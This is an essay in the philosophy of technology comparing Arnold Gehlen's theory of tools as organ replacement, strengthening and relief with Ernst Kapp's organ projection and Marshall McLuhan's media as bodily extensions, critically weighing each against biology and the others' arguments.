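# Arnold Gehlen's theory of technology as organ replacement, compared with Ernst Kapp, Marshall McLuhan and Günther Anders

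## Gehlen: tools replace, strengthen and relieve human organs

Philosophers of technology have given very different accounts of how a tool relates to its maker's body. Arnold Gehlen argued in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (1957) that tools make up for what the human body lacks, and that in the long run technology replaces living materials and living strength altogether. Ernst Kapp, a German geographer and philosopher, had argued in *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877) that people unconsciously copy their own bodies into their tools. The Canadian literary scholar Marshall McLuhan described media as extensions of the human senses and limbs in *Understanding Media* (1964). Günther Anders, a German-born philosopher and critic of technology, wrote in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956) about the shame people feel before machines that are better made than they are.

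Gehlen (1904–1976) belonged to philosophical anthropology, a German school that used biology, psychology and ethnology to try to explain what a human being is. He was an active member of the Nazi party from 1933, and a National Socialist publisher issued his main work, *Der Mensch* (1940). Scholars still disagree about how much Nazi ideology influenced his anthropology, according to the commentary on Gehlen in *Organismus und Technik* (Liggieri and Tamborini 2021), an anthology on organisms and machines. His book on technology dates from his West German years. A first version appeared in 1949, an expanded one in 1957, and Patricia Lipscomb's English translation, *Man in the Age of Technology*, in 1980.

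### The deficient being

Gehlen calls the human a deficient being (*Mängelwesen*) because it is not adapted to any particular environment. Other animals, in his account, have specialised organs and reliable instincts that tie each species to its own environment. Humans have weak senses, no natural weapons, no fur and unreliable instincts, and their bodies keep embryonic features into adulthood. They can survive only by acting, which means changing whatever surroundings they find to suit themselves.

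Intelligence compensates for these gaps and frees humans from the pressure to adapt their bodies, which other animals cannot escape. Gehlen defines technology, in its widest sense, as the abilities and means with which people make nature serve them, by learning its laws and using one against another. By that definition, technology is as old as the human species and part of human nature.

The idea of the human as a deficient being is ancient. In a myth in Plato's *Protagoras*, Epimetheus gives hides and claws to the animals and has nothing left for humans. Nielsen (2023), in *Tendenz auf mehr Leben*, traces the term to the eighteenth-century philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder. She adds that Gehlen granted it only a "transitional" value, as a starting point for description and not as the name of an essence. According to *Man as a deficient being*, a short entry by DRZE, the German reference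 centre for bioethics, Gehlen's own step was to put the idea at the centre of a whole anthropology.

Gehlen credits Max Scheler, the founder of the school, with the claim that humans have no single natural environment, but he rejects Scheler's explanation for it. Scheler had attributed the human ability to see things objectively to spirit, a centre that could not itself be part of the world it looks at. In the 1955 edition of *Der Mensch*, Gehlen says plainly that he cannot follow Scheler on this point, and his own theory gives action the role that Scheler gave to spirit.

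Biologists have long objected to Gehlen's idea of the human as a deficient being. Beller (2010), in *Anthropologie und Ethik bei Arnold Gehlen*, tested the thesis against current research and found it untenable, because humans are animals well adapted to a social and cultural way of life. Beller also shows that Gehlen accepted the criticism and gave up his earlier rejection of evolutionary theory, though he never reworked his main work accordingly. The sociologist Otto Ullrich objected that a creature with such a specialised brain is not deficient. Both objections seem right, but they weaken Gehlen's theory of tools less than one might expect, because it requires only that there are many things a human body cannot do, does badly or does with effort.

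### Three principles and one aeroplane

Gehlen names three principles by which a tool can serve such a body. Organ replacement (*Organersatz*) means that a tool does what no human organ can do. Weapons, which are among the oldest tools, replace the natural weapons humans never had, and fire also counts as replacement when used for warmth or safety. Organ strengthening (*Organverstärkung*) means that a tool does better what an organ already does. A stone in the hand hits far harder than the bare fist, and the hammer, the microscope and the telephone also multiply natural abilities. Organ relief (*Organentlastung*) means that a tool spares an organ effort, as a cart with wheels makes dragging unnecessary. Gehlen adds that relief tends to go further, from sparing an organ to doing without it and finally to saving labour of every kind.

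Gehlen uses the aeroplane as an example of replacement, strengthening and relief at once. It replaces the wings we lack, far outdoes the flight of any living creature, and spares travellers any exertion of their own over enormous distances.

As the example shows, each principle compares a tool with a body, so more than one can apply to the same tool. A hand-held stone replaces the claw that a tiger has and also strengthens the human fist. "Strengthening" fits the aeroplane less well, because humans had no power of flight to strengthen; the comparison is with birds. A better fit is the earlier term "Organüberbietung", which means outdoing an organ. It comes from a 1953 essay, reprinted in Gehlen's *Anthropologische Forschung*, with a section headed "Organersatz, Organentlastung, Organüberbietung". The three principles were therefore in print by 1953, and they may already appear in the 1949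 version of the technology book.

In *So viel Seele war nie*, an overview of the book, Thies reads the principles as a sequence in which people first compensated for their defects, then improved their performance, and then relieved themselves of bodily work. Gehlen's text does not support this order for the first two, since he places strengthening beside replacement from the beginning. He does have a different theory of stages, which he took from an engineer.

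Gehlen credits three predecessors with deriving the need for technology from the defects of human organs: the economist Werner Sombart, the physician Paul Alsberg and the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. He names them in one sentence, without saying who supplied which step. Alsberg fits the description badly. In *Das Menschheitsrätsel* (1922) he argued that animals adapt their bodies to a difficulty, whereas humans use a tool in the body's place, a principle he called body-elimination (*Körperausschaltung*). For Alsberg, the tool follows a logic foreign to the body rather than lengthening the arm, and people's bodies grow weaker as they rely on it. Weak organs are then at least as much a result of technology as a reason for it, which conflicts with the order of cause and effect in Gehlen's argument and agrees better with the biology in Beller.

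Gehlen could use Alsberg's idea of elimination. His own word for switching off an organ, *Organausschaltung*, is formed just like Alsberg's term. Gehlen cites Alsberg's book, so that debt is documented. He probably took the word from there too, but he does not mark it as borrowed.

### From grown things to made things

Defects of the body explain a spear or a coat quite well but explain much less about a chemical works. Gehlen next claims that the tendency to replace organs spread beyond the body and became a replacement of the organic as such, which he counts among the most important results of the whole history of culture.

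The change runs along two lines, and the first concerns materials. In the Middle Ages people still built ships, bridges, wagons and most implements from wood, and burned wood for heat. Since then metal, concrete, coal and synthetic materials have largely taken its place. Steel cable has replaced leather and hemp, aniline dyes have replaced indigo and purple, and manufactured drugs have replaced nearly all medicinal herbs. Gehlen expected plastic to replace sheet steel in car bodies. Following the sociologist Hans Freyer, he describes an end point where chemists specify the properties they want instead of looking for a suitable material.

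The other line concerns power. As long as wood was the main material and tame animals the main source of power, the speed at which plants and animals grow limited material culture and, in the end, population. The steam engine and the combustion engine removed that limit. Gehlen grants that coal and oil are remains of past life, but they made humanity independent of what grows back each year. Hydroelectric and nuclear power ended the remaining dependence on organic sources.

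Gehlen calls the rule behind this development of technology "rather enigmatic" and draws on the French philosopher Henri Bergson to explain it. He had written an essay on Bergson in 1952, according to the list of works in Universität Regensburg's *Arnold Gehlen Gesamtausgabe*. In *Creative Evolution* (1907), Bergson argued that we can understand the intellect only in connection with action. The intellect serves to make things, which requires solid material that holds still. It therefore only partly grasps what is fluid in reality, and it cannot grasp what is truly alive in living things at all. Gehlen concludes that people replace the organic with the inorganic because they understand the inorganic so much better. He writes that mathematics describes dead matter with astonishing accuracy, while we know hardly more about what life really is than the first Greek philosophers did.

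That was a bold claim to publish four years after Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA, and it has not held up well. In the introduction to their anthology, Liggieri and Tamborini point to gene editing and biorobotics and describe the evolved organism as a toolbox for engineers. Technology is using living matter as a material again, so it no longer moves only from the organic to the inorganic. The reason Gehlen borrowed from Bergson still holds in a weaker form, because engineers still work with what is understood well enough to use, which now includes living things.

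### What the worker hands over

Gehlen's stages of technology come from Hermann Schmidt (1894–1968), a physicist and pioneer of control engineering whom many call the father of Berlin cybernetics. Gehlen quotes them from Schmidt's 1954 article in the journal of the Association of German Engineers. Schmidt describes how human work passes step by step into devices, a process both men call objectivation.

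| Stage | What the human still supplies | What has passed into the device |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Muscle power and mental guidance | The work of a single organ, such as the blow of the fist |
| Powered machine | Mental guidance | Muscle power as well |
| Automaton | The purpose | Guidance and correction as well |

Gehlen's own contribution is the remark that at each stage people hand over something deeper inside themselves, first the outer organ, then bodily strength, and then the control of action. He thought the last step was due at the time he was writing, and mentioned electronic computers that solved differential equations faster and better than people. He also thought it entirely possible that a car could steer itself and so relieve its driver.

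Humans set the purpose at every stage. Schmidt's automaton reaches, without our help, a goal that we have set. In their commentary on Gehlen in *Organismus und Technik*, Ragnar Fehrensen, Jürgen Meutgens and Marco Zivkovic suggest a further stage, autonomy, in light of artificial intelligence and robotics. They ask whether people would be happy if machines relieved them of everything, including their own decisions. Gehlen's theory of institutions partly answers this worry. The philosopher Agostino Cera reads Gehlen's institutions, such as law and family, as a counterweight to the danger of too much relief.

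Gehlen clearly drew on Schmidt, whom he quotes at length. Liggieri, who edited Schmidt's papers, reports that Gehlen also influenced Schmidt, and that Schmidt had learned a good deal from Kapp.

### The circle of action and the pull of automatism

Gehlen calls the form of control that passes into the automaton the circle of action (*Handlungskreis*). A person plans a movement, carries it out, feels or sees whether it succeeded, corrects the next attempt, and after enough repetition does it from habit. Someone learning to drive in a nail goes round this circle with every blow, from the nail to the eye, to the hand, and back to the nail. Speech works the same way, because speakers hear themselves. Habit is itself a form of relief. Gehlen quotes the physiologist Richard Wagner, who observed that once an action has become routine, the cerebral cortex is free again for rarer and more demanding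 tasks.

Gehlen notes that Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, had found the same pattern. Wiener called it feedback, meaning behaviour whose result affects later behaviour. For the circle of action, Gehlen refers to his own *Der Mensch*, first published eight years before Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948). He therefore seems to cite Wiener more as support for the idea than as its source, although he kept revising *Der Mensch* and could have adopted Wiener's terms in later editions.

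Gehlen's circle of action helps him explain why machines fascinate people as well as meet their needs, which his idea of the deficient being does not explain. He argues that part of the drive behind technology is a fascination with automatism, meaning any process that runs and repeats by itself. This fascination is older than reason and does not depend on usefulness. For most of history people satisfied it through magic. They wanted nature to keep its rhythm, so they performed rites when the rains failed and tried to ward off eclipses and monstrous births, which they saw as breaches of the normal order. A magic formula was supposed to work like a switch. If spoken correctly and repeated exactly, it set forces going that then worked by themselves. Clocks, engines and rotating machinery fulfilled the same desire only much later. Gehlen says that magic also brought a kind of relief, because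 it eased people's fear and helplessness before natural powers, while tools eased their labour.

Gehlen argues that people respond to automatism because they recognise themselves in it. They cannot see directly what they are, so they interpret themselves through things that are not human, such as gods, animal ancestors, shadows and reflections. A human being is largely an automatism. The heart beats and the lungs breathe without instruction, and walking and practised handwork run almost as smoothly. Gehlen uses the term "resonance" for people's response to things built like themselves, such as the circling stars or a running engine.

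The idea is attractive but thinly supported. Gehlen offers no experiments, only examples: young people's fascination with cars, the businessmen and politicians who consult astrologers, and the centuries that inventors spent on perpetual motion. He overstates the last example when he says that none of those inventors expected any practical effect, since Robert Fludd's design of 1618 was supposed to drive a millstone. Still, people are devoted to machines far beyond their usefulness, and a theory of bodily defects alone could not explain why. Gehlen uses the circle of action and the wish for relief to explain only the overall direction of technical development, and leaves it to physics and engineering to explain how a motor works and why it has the parts it has. He agrees with Schmidt that nobody chose that direction, and quotes the industrialist Walther Rathenau, who described mechanisation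 as an involuntary process that had grown up unnoticed.

Gehlen sharply limits the likeness between machines and living bodies. A regulator is a device that adjusts its output according to the result of that output. In a hot-water tank, for example, a thermometer measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off. The body keeps its blood pressure steady in the same way. When pressure rises, nerves in the wall of the aorta signal to the lower brain, the outer vessels widen, blood drains away from the aorta and the pressure drops. The process then reverses. The two loops consist of entirely different things, and Gehlen insists that their sameness of form, which he calls isomorphism, implies no sameness of substance. Building a regulator moves a soulless copy of one life process into the outside world, but it brings no one closer to making life. Gehlen knew of no technical copy at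 all for other processes, such as cell division.

Gehlen adds that the engineers who built the first regulators did not know they were reproducing anything in the body, and only found out afterwards. Kapp had made a very similar claim about tools in general eighty years earlier. Gehlen's remark is a little hard to reconcile with his own insistence that the oldest inventions, above all the wheel, had no model in nature.

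## Kapp: tools as unconscious copies of the body

Kapp thought that people create all technology the way they created Gehlen's regulators, by copying their bodies without realizing it. He called this organ projection (*Organprojektion*). In his definition, people unconsciously transfer the form, working relations and normal proportions of their bodies to the things they make. They later notice the likeness and can then learn about their bodies from their tools.

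Kapp (1808–1896) was a classical philologist who taught history and geography at a school in Minden. He had to give up his post after attacking the Prussian bureaucracy in an 1849 pamphlet, and he emigrated to Texas, where he farmed and campaigned against slavery. A fellow exile who visited in 1853 found Hegel's works in the house, according to Harun Maye and Leander Scholz's introduction to the 2015 edition of Kapp's *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik*. Kapp returned to Germany in the 1860s and published the *Grundlinien*, the first book presented as a philosophy of technology, in his late sixties.

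Kapp took the word "projection" from the physiologists of his time, who used it for the way we refer our sensations to objects outside us. As Timmermans explains in *L'influence hégélienne sur la Philosophie de la technique d'Ernst Kapp* (2003), Kapp greatly broadened the term. In Kapp's use, projection creates the object and can follow any form or process of the body.

### Hammer, axe and telegraph cable

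Kapp's simplest example is the hammer. The forearm with its clenched fist is the natural hammer, perhaps with a stone in the fist to strengthen it. The simplest artificial copy is a stone on a wooden handle. The handle lengthens the arm, and the stone is the fist's replacement (*Ersatz*). Wilckens's 1879 review, *Eine Philosophie der Technik*, keeps close to Kapp's wording and gives the rest of the series. Cutting edges copy fingernails and front teeth, the drill copies a stiff index finger, the saw and the file copy a row of teeth, and the bowl copies the hollow hand. Tools also take on the body's movements. A bar held in a lifting hand lifts with it and becomes a lever.

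Kapp supports this with evidence from the linguist Lazar Geiger. The word "mill" goes back to a root that meant rubbing with the fingers or crushing with the teeth, and the Latin verb for sculpting originally meant scratching with the nails. Geiger concluded that words for bodily actions are older than the tools later used for those actions, and that people found the first tools more than they invented them. If he was right, people did the work by hand before they had tools for it, but that does not show that the tools got their shape from the hand.

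The American axe is Kapp's model case. In Texas he had learned that it worked far better than a German axe. He quotes a backwoodsman who had his own "Philosophy of the Axe", a phrase Ludwig Noiré repeated in his 1880 book on tools. Kapp calls this axe an absolutely finished tool because its proportions faithfully reproduce those of its organic model, and an illustration in his book pairs it with a human arm. Brey (2000), in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, points out Kapp's strict rule that a tool can get its proper form only from the organ whose power it increases.

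The axe supports only the weaker claim that tools fit the body, but Kapp tends to treat this fit as proof that they copy it. A handle has to suit the arm that swings it, so woodcutters who kept whatever worked would, over generations, end up with one that matches the arm. Shoes match feet for the same reason.

Kapp thought the telegraph cable was his clearest proof. In passages that Neuffer (2019) quotes in *Zwecklose Technik*, he says that no other device reproduces its organic model so exactly, and that no organ is so easy to recognise in its copy as the nerve in the cable. Kapp writes that nerves are the cables of the animal body and telegraph cables the nerves of humanity. He adds that they must be, because organ projection goes on unconsciously. With that "must", Kapp assumes the theory the example was supposed to prove. A plainer explanation is that anything that carries an electrical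 signal over a distance through wet surroundings needs a conductor and some insulation.

The other half of the theory, learning about the body from the tool, holds up better. Kapp says that people unconsciously build a mechanism on an organic model and later use it to explain the organism. Physiologists took the words lever, hinge and screw from mechanics to describe how joints move. Kapp finds the same exchange in the steam engine, the railway network (which he compares to blood vessels), language and finally the state, which he calls the "total projection" of the human organism. In his chapter on the state, he points out that "constitution" means both a body's condition and a state's basic order.

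This kind of learning doesn't depend on unconscious copying. A physiologist can learn about the heart from a pump whether or not its inventor unconsciously modelled it on the heart. Such comparisons can also mislead. Comparing nerves to telegraph wires, for example, could suggest that nerve signals travel much faster than they do. Hermann von Helmholtz had shown in 1850 that they travel at only about thirty metres a second, far slower than telegraph signals.

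Both halves come from Hegel. He held that spirit can know itself only by going out of itself into deeds and works, which he calls externalisation (*Entäußerung*), and recognising itself there. Kapp kept this process but replaced spirit with the living body. He relied on later writers, mainly Carl Gustav Carus and Eduard von Hartmann, for the idea that the copying is unconscious. Timmermans adds that Kapp wanted externalisation without alienation. Ludwig Feuerbach had argued that people become alienated from their own best qualities by projecting them onto God, and Kapp insisted that tools must never alienate their makers in this way.

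### A perfect body or a deficient one

Kapp and Gehlen start from opposite pictures of the human body. Kapp calls the human the "ideal animal" and the peak of all organic development on Earth. In his account, the first humans faced wild beasts unarmed and were a match for them. To give some idea of their strength, he asks the reader to imagine a single person who can knock down an ox with his fist, break iron with his hands, swing on a trapeze and cross a chasm on a rope. Because such a creature could live without technology, Kapp's theory treats technology as a source of self-knowledge, whereas Gehlen's deficient being needs it to survive.

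In *Ernst Kapp und die Anthropologie der Medien*, Maye and Scholz (2019) argue that because of this difference historians are wrong to count Kapp as a forerunner of prosthesis theory, by which they mean the view that tools are artificial parts for an incomplete body. In their introduction to Kapp's book, they name Sigmund Freud and Gehlen as its main representatives. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), Freud called the human a "prosthetic god", a weak animal that has equipped itself with auxiliary organs, although these have not grown onto its body and still give it a good deal of trouble. Thies, by contrast, says in passing that Kapp already held a theory of organ compensation similar to Gehlen's.

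Kapp's hammer passage gives some support to both. It contains the word "replacement", and Neuffer reads the tool there as a prosthesis. Brey also finds that Kapp tends to see tools as replacing organs more than adding to them. But the stone replaces a working fist, which Kapp has just called a natural hammer. In Gehlen's terms, the stone strengthens this organ rather than standing in for a missing one.

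Kapp also describes something close to organ relief. In his account, tools freed the hand from constant contact with rough material, so it grew softer and more flexible and could then make better tools. But he describes no defect that tools make up for. He even refuses to count a real prosthesis as organ projection. He considered the iron hand of the knight Götz von Berlichingen a "mechanical frame", a makeshift for a lost limb, and its maker had copied the hand on purpose.

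One passage in Kapp is hard to reconcile with Maye and Scholz's claim that his theory could hardly be more different from theories of deficiency. In an extract translated as *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (2018), Kapp recalls a meeting of the Berlin Philosophical Society in the early 1860s. Carl Schultzenstein said there that humans everywhere have had to invent a way of life, so that in them art and science take the place of animal instinct. Kapp quotes this statement, which Gehlen could have written, with approval, though he seems more interested in the reply by the socialist Ferdinand Lassalle, who called this "absolute self-production" the deepest thing about humankind.

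On the whole, Maye and Scholz are right about Kapp's starting point. Thies's reading is also defensible if the comparison covers only what tools do for an organ, not why humans need them. His reading is also old, since Wilckens defined organ projection as the "technical supplementing of human organs" only two years after Kapp's book came out.

Neither picture of the body fits biology well. Kapp's ideal animal ranks above all others, but evolution does not rank species. His first human combines the abilities of several performers, each of whom would have needed years of training.

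Gehlen's idea of the deficient being has attracted more criticism. Humans cool themselves by sweating better than almost any other mammal, can run for hours, and throw harder and more accurately than any ape. Thies mentions that apes make tools too. Since apes have strong jaws and arms, a poorly equipped body can't be a precondition for toolmaking. The most damaging objection is that tools came before the modern human body. The oldest known stone tools are about ten times as old as our species, so human bodies evolved among tools, and small teeth and weak jaws may well be a result of cutting and cooking food. Alsberg had already treated bodily weakness as an effect of tool use, and Kapp's remark about the softened hand suggests the same.

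Gehlen's defenders can reply that he meant a comparison. He describes what a human would be as an animal without any culture, and such a creature could not survive. This answers Beller's point that humans are adapted to a cultural way of life fairly well, because it is much the same point, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the order of events.

A better reply is that the lack of specialisation is an advantage. The French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, whom Timmermans discusses, thought that physical unadaptedness was the significant genetic trait of humans. Because humans put new abilities outside their bodies, they never came to depend on one specialised organ and could keep developing in many directions. This view keeps most of what Gehlen needs without the word "deficient". It also brings Gehlen closer to Kapp, who quotes Aristotle's description of the hand as the tool of tools.

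### Inventions without a model

Gehlen also denied that technology imitates nature. He argued that people invented fire-drilling, the bow, the wheel and the flint blade without any natural model. At least in that form, the argument fails against Kapp, because Kapp looks for his models in the human body and doesn't require inventors to have noticed them. He derives blades from nails and teeth. He could trace the fire drill to the turning wrist, since he says that the wrist's movement continues in whatever the hand is holding.

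The examples are a bigger problem for Kapp's theory if every tool must have a model in the body. A turning wrist explains the motion of the fire drill but not the fire. An arm has no obvious counterpart to a bow's bent stave and string. The wheel is the hardest to explain this way, because no human joint can turn all the way round.

Kapp can't treat the wheel as an exception either, because he makes the bodily organism the general model for every particular form of machine, in a sentence that Liggieri and Tamborini quote. In the chapter on the state, he says that he has found the artefacts in his examples to be copies of organic regions "without exception". Brey lists fishing nets, books, lighters, telephones and aeroplanes as things with no clear likeness to any organ. He says that someone could compare a net to webbed fingers, but that anything is similar to anything else in some respect.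 Kapp's claim is even harder to test because he says the copying is unconscious, so an inventor's denial that he had his arm in mind doesn't count against it.

Maye and Scholz suggest that it may matter less whether machines really are projections of the body than what it means to interpret them as if they were. Kapp's theory is more convincing on this reading, but it no longer explains where tools come from, which he plainly wanted to explain. His explanation works best for simple hand tools, where the hand had done the job before, and gets weaker the further he moves from them. Gehlen's examples are enough to show that it doesn't cover everything.

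Gehlen is closest to Kapp when he writes about regulators, which in his account followed Kapp's sequence exactly. Neuffer quotes a similar sentence in which Gehlen describes a human need to interpret oneself into nature and to understand oneself back from there. Both men also set similar limits on the likeness between machines and bodies. Gehlen insists that a regulator and an artery share only a form, and Kapp says that an organ is never part of a machine and that a "mechanical organism" is as absurd as wooden iron.

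Kapp and Gehlen differ on how the match came about. Kapp would say that the engineers had unconsciously copied the body. Gehlen makes no such claim, and the regulator gives no reason to assume unconscious copying, because a shared task is enough to explain the match. A boiler and a circulatory system both have to keep some quantity steady, and feedback is a good way to do it.

### Whether Gehlen used Kapp

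There is no record that Gehlen drew directly on Kapp. Maye and Scholz report that neither Gehlen nor Martin Heidegger engaged with Kapp's work, and that only Ernst Cassirer did so, in a few pages of his *Philosophy of Symbolic Forms* (1925). Gehlen's list of predecessors ends with "and others", but Kapp would hardly belong in it, since he saw no defects in human organs. Gehlen may still have known Kapp's book, or even mentioned him in passing, without discussing his work.

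*Operations of Culture*, a 2018 article on Kapp, finds him "detectable" in Freud, Leroi-Gourhan and McLuhan, but similar ideas are weak evidence of influence because they can arise without borrowing. According to Timmermans, Leroi-Gourhan repeated much of Kapp almost word for word and never cited him, whereas the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem referred to Kapp openly. Neuffer says that Kapp had very little influence in his own time and that theories like his keep appearing without mention of him.

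Some of Kapp's thinking probably reached Gehlen indirectly, most likely through Hermann Schmidt, who had learned from Kapp and whom Gehlen quotes. Both links are documented. Schmidt's "objectivation" of human work also sounds similar to Kapp's externalisation. Gehlen's remark about the regulators may have come by this route too, but that is a guess.

Gehlen may also have learned of Kapp's idea through Cassirer, though there is less evidence for this. Besides the pages of 1925, Cassirer wrote an essay called *Form und Technik* (1930), in which he traced a line from Hegel through Marx to Kapp, as Grigenti notes in *Ernst Kapp* (2016). Gehlen could have read either text, but that is no evidence that he took anything from them. Alsberg, whom Gehlen did cite, is an unlikely source for the idea because he denied that a tool lengthens the arm. A reader who knew Kapp's subject only through Alsberg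 would have learned something close to the opposite of organ projection.

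## McLuhan: media extend the senses and numb them

Unlike Alsberg, Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980) thought that every tool and medium extends the body in some way, and that people lose awareness as a result. He taught English literature in Toronto and became famous within months of publishing *Understanding Media: The Extensions of Man* (1964). He used "extension" to mean any medium or tool that carries a human sense, limb or faculty beyond the body.

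McLuhan uses the word "medium" for nearly everything people make. In a passage that Brey quotes, he counts a thing as a medium if it adds power or speed to something people already do. Clothing helps the skin keep the body warm. A house does the same for a family, so McLuhan calls it a collective skin. Roads speed up the work of feet and backs. Radio and the telephone are long-distance ears, and print extends the eye. Television is a medium for the same reason clothing is, because it takes over part of what the body does, whatever programme is on.

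McLuhan distinguished electric media from all other technologies. A hammer or a wheel extends one part of the body, whereas the central nervous system coordinates all the parts. He thought that the telegraph, radio, television and computers coordinate society in the same way, because they bring together information from everywhere at once. In his introduction, he writes that people extended their bodies in space during the mechanical ages and have now extended the nervous system itself. He expected one more step, the technological simulation of consciousness.

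This comparison has the same weakness as Kapp's telegraph cable comparison, since any two networks that carry signals will be alike in some ways. In his introduction to the 1994 edition, Lewis Lapham admits that McLuhan knew almost nothing about clinical neurology, and adds that McLuhan kept reminding readers to take his proposition as a literary trope, not a scientific theory. But McLuhan also used medicine to explain what causes extensions, so it is fair to ask whether his medical claims are right.

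### Narcissus and the wheel

In his fourth chapter, McLuhan retells the myth of Narcissus, the youth who fell in love with his reflection in the water. He connects the name with *narcosis*, the Greek word for numbness, and says that Narcissus took the reflection for another person and so did not love himself. On this reading, the image was an extension of Narcissus, and it dulled his perceptions so much that the nymph Echo could not reach him even with fragments of his own speech.

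To explain why an extension should numb anyone, McLuhan draws on the stress researcher Hans Selye and another medical researcher, Adolphe Jonas. As he reports them, the body resorts to "autoamputation" when it can neither locate nor avoid the cause of an irritation. The nervous system protects itself by cutting off the organ, sense or function causing trouble. McLuhan concedes that neither man was trying to explain inventions. Jonas was writing about illness. *Jonas on 'Jimmy'*, on the website McLuhan's New Sciences, quotes Jonas's case of a man who stayed silent when his wife pleaded with him to take time off. The man developed severe headaches, for which doctors could find no cause, and took five to ten aspirins a day.

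McLuhan's example is the wheel, which he calls an extension of the foot. Writing and money speeded up trade, so people had more to carry and less time to carry it. To relieve the strain, they transferred the work of the foot to the wheel. McLuhan also calls this a self-amputation, because the body gives up the function that the wheel takes over. The wheel performs this single function, "feet in rotation", far more intensely than feet did. This creates a new strain, which the nervous system can bear only by blocking perception. Because "self-amputation forbids self-recognition", as McLuhan puts it, people fail to see that the wheel is a part of themselves.

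The remaining senses have to adjust as well. McLuhan thinks sensation always adds up to 100 per cent, so anything that intensifies one sense changes the share of the others. When films gained sound, for example, mime and movement mattered less. McLuhan also thinks people end up serving their extensions as a servomechanism serves its machine. His examples are the cowboy serving his horse and the executive serving his clock.

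McLuhan's account of the wheel gets the dates wrong. The oldest known wheeled vehicles come from the fourth millennium BC, around the time writing began, and coins appeared almost three thousand years later. Heavy loads may still have led to the wheel, since people were moving harvests, clay and stone long before they had coins.

McLuhan's physiology is a bigger problem, because his evidence for numbness comes from shock. He mentions people who have lost their families, people who fall without warning, and dental patients who turned up the noise in their headphones until they no longer felt the drill. Each of these experiences overwhelms the senses, but pushing a cart does not. If the wheel relieves a strain, McLuhan still has to explain why the relief would itself be a shock, and he says only that the wheel amplifies what the foot did.

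A weaker claim about attention is still defensible. McLuhan's definition limits the numbing to "direct inspection and awareness" of whatever the medium extends. In a plainer statement, quoted in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan’s quotations*, he compares the numbing to Freud's idea of repression and says that people remain unaware of the psychic and social effects. People do stop noticing things they use every day, but habit explains this well enough without McLuhan's idea of amputation.

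### The price of relief

Like McLuhan, Gehlen used a wheeled cart as an example, in his case of organ relief. Both think that people invent things partly because effort is a strain, and both describe a history in which technology takes over the work of the limbs first and the control of actions last. Gehlen's history ends with Schmidt's automaton, and McLuhan's with a nervous system outside the body, a development he calls a "desperate and suicidal autoamputation".

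Gehlen thinks relief frees people's higher faculties. McLuhan sounds much more alarmed because he thinks it makes them lose awareness of the faculty they have extended.

The same action can involve both Gehlen's relief and McLuhan's numbing, because relief frees attention for one thing by taking it from another. A practised carpenter no longer attends to her grip on the hammer, so she can think about the joint she is making. Brey describes an effect that neither Gehlen nor McLuhan mentions. With practice, a blind man stops noticing his cane and feels the world through it, which makes him much more aware of the street.

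The two claims do conflict over how much awareness is lost. In Gehlen's circle of action, a bent nail is enough to bring the carpenter's attention back to her hand. McLuhan describes a general numbness that raises the threshold for every kind of perception, which would leave little attention free for higher tasks. Gehlen's account fits skilled work better, since skilled people usually notice at once when a tool goes wrong.

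McLuhan's warning is stronger where a device takes over one of the higher faculties. A driver who follows spoken directions is free to talk to her passengers, but she may not be able to find the way home without the device. Gehlen's argument works as long as the mind has something more demanding to move on to, and machines that navigate, calculate and write leave fewer such tasks. Even here, people mainly lose a skill, and they can know that they have lost it, unlike McLuhan's Narcissus, who did not recognize his own reflection.

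### Function without form

Kapp held that tools share the form of the organs they extend, so a hook had to have the form of a bent finger. McLuhan claims only that tools take over functions of the body and strengthen them. Brey considers this perhaps the most important difference between the two. McLuhan's version is easier to defend. The wheel was a problem for Kapp because no human joint turns all the way round, but McLuhan only needs it to move a load, as feet do. A telephone looks nothing like an ear, but it lets people hear over a distance.

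Brey adds that McLuhan, unlike Kapp, points out parallels between tools and organs without explaining them. This is a little unfair, because McLuhan does propose a cause in the Narcissus chapter, which is relief from overload. But this could explain only why people wanted help with their loads, not why they came up with a wheel instead of, say, a better sledge.

Kapp and McLuhan differ most on self-knowledge. In Kapp's account, toolmakers eventually recognise their own bodies in what they have made, whereas McLuhan's Narcissus looks straight at his own image without recognising it. Neuffer thinks that the two men understand unconscious self-knowledge in a similar way, but this plays down the role of numbness in McLuhan's account, where it prevents Narcissus from recognising himself.

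McLuhan thought people could escape this numbness. At the end of the Narcissus chapter, he says that the electric age has made people aware, for the first time, of technology as an extension of their bodies. In the next chapter, he says that the meeting of two media can free people from their trance. He had already urged people in 1962 to realise that the gadget they love is "a bit of yourself out there", because otherwise they would never get free of it.

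These passages bring McLuhan closer to Kapp, but they are hard to reconcile with his claim that people must numb their nervous systems to survive electric technology. *Medien verstehen*, a 2017 German essay collection, warns that McLuhan contradicts himself on almost every important point.

Kapp and McLuhan also had different kinds of knowledge in mind. Kapp's physiologist understands a joint better by thinking about a hinge, while McLuhan wanted people to notice what a medium was doing to them. Someone could learn a good deal about hearing from the telephone without noticing how it had changed her friendships, so Kapp's view of physiologists and McLuhan's view of everyone else can both be right.

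### Things no organ can do

McLuhan's theory has counterexamples too. Brey lists electric lighting, explosives, electromagnets, ionizers and roads as things that don't resemble the workings of any human organ in an interesting way. No part of the body gives off even a modest amount of light. Brey argues that comparisons as abstract as saying an ionizer and a hand both "transform matter" make the theory hollow.

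Electric light is an especially awkward case for the claim that media extend the senses, because it is McLuhan's model of what a medium can do. He says that it has no content, yet it ended the division between night and day, so that people could drive and play ball all night. A lamp gives the eyes light to see by but does not itself see. In this it resembles a farm, which supplies the stomach with food, and few people would call a farm an extension of the stomach. The comparison weakens a reply McLuhan could make, that a lamp extends sight into the dark.

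Brey proposes a different thesis, that artefacts extend the means by which people carry out their intentions. Body and mind are the original set of means, and artefacts add to it. Some amplify what an organ already does, as a telescope amplifies sight. Others, such as magnets, give the body an ability it never had. Brey says that this thesis has no counterexamples, and he seems to be right, but the thesis is nearly trivial, because saying that a useful object gives its user a means to an end is close to saying that it is useful.

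Steinert (2016), in *Taking stock of extension theory of technology*, separates four positions that people tend to confuse: that technology extends the human organism, the lived body and its senses, people's intentions, or their faculties. He finds limitations in all four. Separating them makes it clear that the lamp counts against a theory about organs or faculties but not against one about intentions.

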